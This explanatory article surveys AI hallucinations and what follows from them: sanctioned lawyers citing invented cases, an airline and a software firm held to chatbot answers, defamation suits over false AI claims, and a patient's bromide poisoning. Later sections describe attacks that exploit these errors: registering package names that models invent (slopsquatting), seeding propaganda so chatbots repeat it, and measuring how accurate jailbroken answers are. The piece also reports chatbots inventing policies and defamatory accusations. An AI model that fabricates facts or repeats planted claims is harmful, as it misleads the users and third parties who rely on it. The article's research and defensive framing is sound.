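A random spot check of three of the 60 cases would have missed all 14 fakes about 44% of the time, and a check of ten would have missed them about 5% of the time. If only one case had been fake, a check of ten would have missed it five times out of six. American courts require lawyers to read every case they cite.

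Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another seller in the same suit, noticed the fakes and sent Feldman a list. Feldman asked MacMull to check his new draft, but MacMull refused and told the court. When Failla demanded an explanation, Feldman sent one that compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria. To show that he had behaved better than the lawyers in Mata, he also attributed a quotation to the ruling in that case, but the words came from a law firm's article about it. While waiting for a hearing, he submitted another brief, which also cited a case that did not exist.

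Feldman said under oath that he had found cases through Google and then put the first brief through three rounds of AI checks. He never checked the citations himself. He could have used the main legal databases for free at a bar association library, but said he hadn't had time.

On 5 February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a decision on its defence. She considered whether Feldman had acted in bad faith or harmed others, whether his conduct formed a pattern, and whether he had corrected his errors or was likely to repeat them. She gave the pattern heavy weight because he had continued after clear warnings. Failla wrote that she objected to the refusal to verify AI output, not to the use of AI in legal research.

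Affable itself had done nothing wrong in court, but a 1962 Supreme Court decision binds clients to what their lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy law blog's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) says the client's remedy is presumably to sue the lawyer for malpractice. Affable would then have to pay for a second case, against a lawyer who works alone and may not have much money.

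In October, Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 of the $43,086.59 requested by the lawyers who had uncovered the fake citations. According to National Law Review (2026), she accepted their rate of $575 an hour but cut the fees by 10%, largely because of Feldman's limited means. Those figures imply about 73 hours of work. Eslinger (2026), in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, reports that Feldman had given the lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly.

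### Law firms and judges

A judge may also fault a lawyer's employer for invented cases. In Rivera v. Triad Properties, an Alabama case that ended in $47,000 in sanctions, Judge Anna Manasco found that the lawyer Joshua Watkins had repeatedly misled the court about his use of AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) quotes her criticism of his firm, which paid for the AI and encouraged its lawyers to use it, but had not explained how it enforced any rules about responsible use. Manasco also believed a client who said Watkins had never told her about the trouble his AI use had caused in her family's lawsuit.

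Fake citations don't always lose a case. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a brief. A law clerk had caught others in an earlier draft, but the lawyer had asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his request. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits (AFP report, carried by The Straits Times).

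Feldman, Schwartz and the Louisiana lawyer all asked a chatbot or another AI tool about text that AI had written. A model can repeat or confirm an invented case, but a search of a legal database usually won't find it.

Judges have made the same mistake. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, describes a federal judge's temporary order against a Mississippi law restricting how schools teach about diversity. The order cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented passages of the law and attributed statements to people who did not exist. The judge said a law clerk had used AI and called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 an appeals court vacated a later injunction in the case and gave the case to another judge. The law's challengers lost the protection they had won, although the appeals court also thought the judge had ignored governing law.

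An Oklahoma state judge has admitted using ChatGPT for research and issuing an order that cited two nonexistent cases. A judge's error could be harder to undo than a lawyer's, because a court order takes effect at once and the losing side may have to appeal to correct it.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, had about 120 cases in May 2025 and 2,184 by 10 October 2026. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough for inclusion, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

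In September 2026 Charlotin said that growth had levelled off. The published totals support this if he meant the rate at which new cases appear. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives the total for December 2025.

| Period | Total at the end | Cases added per day |
|---|---|---|
| May to 29 December 2025 | About 712 | Between 2 and 3 |
| 30 December 2025 to 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
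| 18 May to 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The pace roughly doubled around the turn of the year and then held roughly steady. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) is less reassuring. It reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Both accounts can be true, since most of the increase could have come before the spring. The daily rates also depend on when Charlotin learns of a decision, which may be months after the court issued it.

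The database can't show how often lawyers cite invented cases. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, and may leave out citations that a lawyer withdrew before the judge ruled on them. Volunteers report many of the entries, so countries where people follow the project closely may be overrepresented. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so a steady number of entries could mean a falling error rate if more lawyers are using AI.

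Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in the database in October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Not every entry led to a punishment. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. Among the 158 entries with a recorded sum, which could include opponents' legal fees as well as fines, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Vaquill also cites several rulings in which judges wrote that they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest sooner.

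Vaquill found the AI tool named in only 117 of the lawyers' entries. About half of those list ChatGPT or another GPT model, but some 30 to 40 list products sold to lawyers, which also hallucinate. ChatGPT may lead only because more people use it.

According to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, 90% of the law firms in 114 American cases were small or had only one lawyer. Small firms may have less money for research services and fewer colleagues to check a draft. Large firms may also catch more of their errors before filing, so the figure is weak evidence of which lawyers use AI most.

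The company LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors from the database, according to Legal Reader. Invented citations made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Just looking up each citation could therefore have caught more than half of the errors.

### Air Canada's refund advice

Customers usually have less reason than lawyers to doubt a chatbot's answer, especially when the chatbot belongs to the company that sets the rules. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Before booking flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel.

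Moffatt applied for the refund within a week and sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it carelessly, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that a business must take reasonable care over what it tells its customers, and that Air Canada had not taken such care to keep its chatbot accurate.

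Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives told customers, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

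The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, and shouldn't have to check one against the other. Air Canada also said its contract terms protected it, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and would have paid C$979.48 at the lower fares. Rivers awarded the difference, C$650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to a more expensive mistake.

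The case may not have involved a hallucination. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the chatbot may have worked from a script that was wrong or out of date. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Rivers' reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and an operator has even less control over a language model's wording than over a script's.

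### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, an AI customer support system for Cursor, a program that helps people write software, invented a company policy. Some users had found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them asked customer support about it, the AI system sent a reply, signed "Sam", saying that a new policy limited each subscription to one device.

The explanation was plausible because many software companies do have such limits. Users who believed it announced online that they were cancelling their subscriptions. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell apologised, said that people could use Cursor on several machines, and blamed the logouts on a change meant to improve security. The company refunded the user who had asked and said it would label AI replies from its support address.

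Much of the harm in this case fell on the company, which lost customers and reputation. A label would have warned users that the reply might be wrong, but they had nowhere obvious to check it, because no page would have said that the policy didn't exist.

### Walters v. OpenAI

A false answer can also harm someone who neither asked for it nor saw it. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT's summary included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

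The court first considered whether a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen OpenAI's warnings. According to the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, ChatGPT had at first responded that it couldn't open the link he gave it. He found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

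The court also found no evidence of fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes hallucinate. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's reply that this argument would make a developer liable for any mistake, however careful it had been. Negligence is judged against what a careful company would do, and Walters offered no evidence of that standard. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and the court found that OpenAI had done neither.

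Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. Goldman, a law professor, thinks a case this weak offers limited guidance. He notes that if warnings alone can defeat a defamation claim, there will be no more lawsuits like this one. He also worries about judging OpenAI by industry standards, since a company of its size largely sets them.

A claimant with a better case could use the kind of evidence that Walters lacked, such as a competitor's much lower hallucination rate. A court might then ask why the defendant's rate is higher, though such rates are hard to compare fairly.

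### Later defamation suits

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has had more success than Walters. He settled a suit against Meta in August 2025 over false statements by its chatbot, then sued Google in Delaware over false claims that included accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams let the Google case continue. At this stage, Delaware law requires only that Starbuck could conceivably win if the facts he alleges are true.

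The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) quotes Adams' reasons for not following the decision in Walters. The Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence about what Riehl knew and believed, and no such evidence existed yet in Delaware. Delaware law also doesn't require a claimant to prove that anyone believed the false statement. Google argued that its warnings made it obvious that the answers were unreliable, but Adams said she couldn't judge that without knowing which users had seen which warnings.

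To show that other people had seen the false statements, Starbuck relied partly on an answer he said he got from Google's AI, that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe one answer from a system he accused of constantly lying. Adams replied that it was at least possible that the system kept such records and that its answer was accurate. The number may well be another hallucination, since a model can invent an exact figure as easily as an exact date of birth. Starbuck also said that two people had asked him whether the claims were true, which is better evidence that somebody else had read them.

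In June 2026, a court in Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google. Its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely associated two publishers with scams and subscription traps. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the sources it linked to made that connection.

Search engines have some legal protection because they point to other people's pages. The Munich court ruled that an AI summary was Google's own statement, because it made claims that appeared in none of the search results. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* reports that the court answered that the summaries would be pointless if users had to check them all. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is challenging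 the ruling.

The law professor Eugene Volokh expects a similar result in the United States. A law called Section 230 protects websites from liability for information that someone else provides. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), he argues that it doesn't protect a company whose own program turns harmless text into a false accusation. Claimants would still have to prove the rest of their case, including fault.

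### A patient with bromide poisoning

In August 2025 three doctors at the University of Washington published the case of a 60-year-old man in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, became increasingly paranoid, and began to see and hear things that weren't there. He spent three weeks in hospital. He had accidentally poisoned himself by using sodium bromide in place of table salt (sodium chloride) for three months.

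The man had read that table salt was bad for him and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He told the doctors he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, a similar question, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

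The answer may not have been a hallucination. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, so ChatGPT may have correctly answered a question about chemistry that the man meant as a question about food. It may also have given a warning that he left out when he described the conversation. The case shows that a person with no one to check an answer can be badly hurt by it, but a single report can't show how often this happens, or how often chatbots prevent similar mistakes.

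### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises people on welfare for not meeting their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited research that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

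Deloitte replaced the report with a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model in part of the work. In October 2025 the firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the review's main findings and recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte's recommendations may have stayed the same after the references were removed, but that doesn't settle whether they were well founded. References let a reader check how a consultant reached a conclusion, and these conclusions may never have depended on them. Rudge did the checking that Deloitte should have done, and the department received a partial refund.

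### Whose duty it was to check

All these answers were fluent enough to seem written by someone who knew the subject. In most of the cases that led to a payment, including those of Air Canada, Deloitte and Feldman, whoever passed the text on had not checked it against a source, and had to pay even though a program had made the error. A company that uses a chatbot to talk to customers has the duty to check its answers, because the company wrote the policy and can look it up more easily than customers can.

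The developer's liability is less settled. OpenAI paid nothing in Mata, although ChatGPT had generated the fake cases, and it defeated Walters partly because it had warned its users. A similar warning did not protect Google in Munich, where the company had published the summaries itself. A developer that only supplies the model can often leave its customers responsible for checking the answers. That may be harder when the developer publishes the answers as its own.

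## Where tampering and invented answers meet

The invented answers that cost Air Canada and Deloitte money were accidental, but attackers can exploit such errors. Models often repeat the same ones, so an attacker who knows which false name a model tends to produce can register that name and wait for someone to use it. Attackers can also publish falsehoods for chatbots to retrieve. People who jailbreak a chatbot, or use one to hunt for rewards, may also get invented answers.

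### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers build most software partly from packages, pieces of code that other people have published. They download packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on these registries, and neither reviews first uploads. When a model writes code, it often chooses the packages too, and sometimes it names one that doesn't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under that name, and the next programmer who gets the same suggestion may install it. Security specialists call this attack slopsquatting.

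In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024, presented at USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models invent packages. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models and compared the recommended packages with the registries' own lists. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all three from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. These figures are minimums, because the researchers would have counted an invented name as real if someone had already registered it.

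An attacker needs names that come up again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same false name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never reappeared. If programmers ask a certain kind of question *N* times a month, a share *q* of the answers contains the false name, and a share *u* of those programmers install it without checking, an attacker who has registered the name can expect

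*N* × *q* × *u*

installations a month. Suppose *N* is 1,000 and *u* is 10%. A name that appears in every answer brings 100 installations a month, while one that appears once in 10,000 answers brings one in about eight years. A name that recurs is also easier for the attacker to discover.

Making a model's choice of tokens less random only slightly reduces invented package names, because the invented name is often the model's most likely output. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small. They invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named under ordinary settings, and 19.3% when they always chose the most likely token. Retrieval cut the rate to 11.5%. Models can also catch some of these errors afterwards. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether packages were real, three of them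 answered correctly more than 75% of the time.

### What newer models do

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026.

| Model | Invented share of packages named | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
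| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 mini looks best in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. The large gap that Spracklen's team found between open and commercial models has closed, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, which is open-weight. But the best rate has hardly changed since GPT-4 Turbo's 3.6% in the earlier study. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026, and Churilov did not test agents that can look up a package before recommending it.

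All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Registry rules keep outsiders from taking some of these names. More than half of the 104 are one character away from a real package's name, which suggests that the models were reproducing real names with small errors.

Invented packages are easy to overcount. In Python, the name a programmer writes in the code can differ from the name used to install the package, and early versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct code as invented. Fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Similarly, in the test of eight models, counting modules that come with Python itself as inventions would have raised the average from 24.7% to 32.3%.

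### Registered names

Before Spracklen's study, the security researcher Bar Lanyado had published a harmless package under an invented name to see whether anyone would install it. tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026), a blog post, reports that an empty package of this kind had over 30,000 downloads in three months and appeared in the installation instructions of a large technology company's project. Automated scanners and mirrors also download packages, so the download count doesn't show how many people were fooled. The company's instructions are better evidence that someone was fooled, because somebody had to write or accept them.

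Criminals have been slower to use the method than these results might suggest. Of 2,282 names invented by the models in Churilov's study, people registered 25 within about six months. At least one carried malware. Another was empty and a third appeared to be a harmless reservation, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. Researchers and defenders also register such names.

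Churilov's list of names that all five models invented went online by mistake on 30 April 2026 and stayed public until November. About 1% of the published names were registered in that time, the same as for names that had never been public. However, the groups were small, and the comparison would have reliably detected only an increase from 1% to more than 10%.

The models also recommended at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had already removed.

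Once an attacker has registered a package under a name that a chatbot invented, a programmer or agent that checks only whether the package exists will find it and install it. A useful check also has to cover who published the package, how long it has been in the registry and what it contains. Retrieval has the same problem, since a search of the registry will return the attacker's package along with the genuine ones.

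### Web addresses for banks and shops

Models invent web addresses in much the same way. In July 2025 the security company Netcraft reported that it had asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 well-known brands, including banks and retailers. The answers contained 97 different domains, and 64 of them belonged to the right company. Another 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. A criminal could buy an unregistered domain and put up a copy of the brand's login page.

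As with packages, the danger depends on how often a model repeats the same wrong address. A count of different domains doesn't measure this, because a model might give the right address a thousand times and each wrong one once. A bank can also protect itself by buying the most likely false addresses before attackers do, which is cheap for a handful of domains but not for thousands of package names.

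Packages for the language Go often have web addresses as names. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the github.com addresses that coding models produced for these packages did not exist. The models usually got the domain right and made up the rest. An attacker would need to control the account named in the address to exploit such an error.

Netcraft also described a case in which the search-based chatbot Perplexity linked to a phishing site when asked for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo. A criminal had published the site, so Perplexity had not invented the address.

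### The Pravda network

States can use the same opening for propaganda. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites aimed at 49 countries. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that it started in April 2022 and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In 2024 it published about 3.6 million articles. The sites are so awkward to use that researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that people were probably not the main audience. They call the practice LLM grooming, which means mass-producing false stories online to influence what language models write.

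In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories, using three styles of prompt. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of the 450 responses, debunked them in 48% and gave no answer in 18%, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database.

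Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They entered 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the site to support the false claim.

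The type of question mattered a great deal. The totals in the table follow from the study's design, with 32 answers to each prompt.

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on obscure claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Three on false claims that major media had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov's team took this as evidence of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds mostly bad sources and uses them. The researchers argue that if flooding the web had worked in general, Pravda sites should also have turned up in answers about well-known claims.

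The Harvard study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safeguards, and for counting some answers as failures even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. If NewsGuard did count such answers as failures, its 33% figure is too high even for the questions it asked. But the two teams also tested different sets of chatbots, and the Harvard study was small. In that study, Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, well above the average.

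The two explanations also overlap more than the argument suggests. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids whether or not it aims at them, and the user gets the same false answer either way. Sadeghi wrote about gaps in online information in *AI and Data Voids* (2025), three months after the audit. The disagreement matters more for the remedy, because if data voids are the main cause, reliable reporting on neglected subjects would help more than hunting for Russian sites.

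### Later tests of planted claims

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) shows how badly chatbots can do in a data void. Its questions were based on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had hardly covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Claude presented it as true in 28% of those (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34%). In the rest, the models attributed the claim to its source, cast doubt on it or rejected it.

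One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. GDI asked Mistral this eight times. Some answers stated the capture as fact, some attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, with or without a warning, and some reported no evidence for it. A user who asked once could have got any of these.

GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's search. Without the block, those sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it they appeared for one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. A false claim can reach the model through other sites that have repeated it.

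Data voids don't fully explain why chatbots cite sources tied to hostile states. For *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of these citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and the citations were most common on well-documented subjects, where the assistants had other sources to choose from. The answers were generally factual, but they seldom told readers that a source belonged to a state.

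The language of the question may therefore matter more than any covert network. The framing of the question matters too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of answers about the war in Ukraine, and more often when the question was slanted in Russia's favour.

NewsGuard's later audits cover false claims in the news generally, not just Russian ones. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports the company's results with the explanation that developers had made chatbots decline fewer questions and given them web access, which improved many answers but also let in more false claims. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated such claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). But the chatbots did well when NewsGuard's researchers worked with the American broadcaster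 NPR on 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) raises more concern about the AI summaries above some search results.

Nobody has a good measure of how many people see planted claims. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union. The estimate multiplies several rough figures and uses Google searches as a stand-in for what people ask chatbots, so the true number could be very different.

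### Repeating a claim and inventing one

A chatbot that repeats a Pravda story and one that invents a court case both give the user a confident false statement, but only the first has a source. The two errors therefore leave different evidence. Alyukov and colleagues found no made-up web addresses in the chatbots' answers, and several chatbots supported the same false claim in response to the same prompt. Chatbots inventing claims separately would be unlikely to agree so often, though the 104 shared package names show that it can happen. The researchers did not test for hallucination directly and could not rule it out.

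The usual remedies for hallucination don't work well on planted claims. Checking an answer against its source, or against a second answer, may only confirm the planted claim. Training a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer doesn't help if a search has just supplied a false one.

Defences against indirect prompt injection don't stop planted claims either, because a false news story contains no instructions. The model has to judge whether the source is reliable, and results from Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that assistants often don't even label the sources they use.

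### Whether jailbroken answers are true

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot faces the ordinary risk of hallucination and perhaps an extra one. Many jailbreaks reported as successful produce nothing useful. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, for example, some replies only translated the request back into English. They also cite BabyBLUE, a 2024 benchmark for finding unreliable content in apparent jailbreaks. A judge that checks only whether a reply is detailed and on topic can give invented instructions a perfect score.

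Researchers can't easily check harmful answers, because that could mean carrying out the instructions. Nikolić and colleagues found a way around this in 2025. As Huang and colleagues describe it, they made models refuse harmless subjects with answers that are easy to verify, such as mathematics and biology, then tested whether jailbreaks recovered the correct answers. If *a*₀ is the model's accuracy before it was made to refuse, and *a*₁ its accuracy under the jailbreak, the share of accuracy lost is

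( *a*₀ − *a*₁ ) / *a*₀

Nikolić and colleagues called this loss the "jailbreak tax", and for some jailbreak methods it was as high as 92% in mathematics. Huang and colleagues object that subjects such as mathematics may not represent real harmful requests. A long calculation can fail at any step, whereas answering a harmful request may take only a fact that the model can reproduce reliably.

The same formula gives very different results for attacks on commercial models.

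| Test | Accuracy without the jailbreak | With it | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions, first attack | 74% | 32% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4 on the same questions, second attack | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 on hacking tasks, with blocking turned off | 83.6% | 83.0% | Under 1% |

The UK AI Security Institute found that jailbroken answers are about as accurate as an unprotected model's, but this is partly a result of its methods. When it compares how long different models take to break, its experts keep working until they have a strong universal jailbreak, and its description of a strong jailbreak includes this level of accuracy. The results therefore show that skilled people can find jailbreaks that leave a model's abilities intact, but not that a typical jailbreak from an internet forum does so.

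The type of attack probably explains much of the remaining difference. A jailbreak that disguises a request makes the model decode the disguise, and perhaps write in it, while also solving the problem. A false claim of permission leaves the question in plain language, so the model can answer as well as usual. Some jailbreaks also forbid the model to refuse. That might suppress "I don't know" along with "I can't help with that" and lead to more guesses, but none of these studies tested that separately.

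Even if a jailbreak doesn't make a model less accurate, the model can still be wrong as often as it is in normal use. The institute warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Experts can spot errors, as the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did when they checked passwords Claude had invented. A beginner trying to make a weapon often can't, and would struggle to find a chemist to check the answer.

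### False bug reports and the end of curl's rewards

Invented answers can also wear down the people who defend software. A small group led by Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws. Chatbots then made it easy to produce reports of nonexistent flaws, with plausible code, technical terms and a severity rating.

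In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that about a fifth of the year's reports looked like AI output and only about one in 20 of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. The security team had seven members, and three or four of them usually spent half an hour or more on each report. If three people spend half an hour each, 100 reports take 150 hours, or 30 hours for each of the five real flaws among them. Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of January 2026, mainly to remove the incentive to send in invented reports.

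That incentive resembles the one that teaches models to guess, because a reward scheme also has no penalty for a wrong answer. If a flaw earns $1,000, even a report with a 1% chance of being right is worth $10 on average to someone whose chatbot wrote it in a minute. If senders lost a $50 deposit for each invented report, sending one would pay only when it had more than about a 5% chance of being right. But a deposit would discourage honest beginners, and a volunteer project would have to collect the money and settle disputes.

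Few of these senders were attackers in the usual sense, and some probably believed what the chatbot had told them. The maintainers still had to read every report, because ignoring a real one could leave a flaw unfixed on all those devices. They did not object to AI in general. In September 2025 a researcher sent them a list of problems found with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes.
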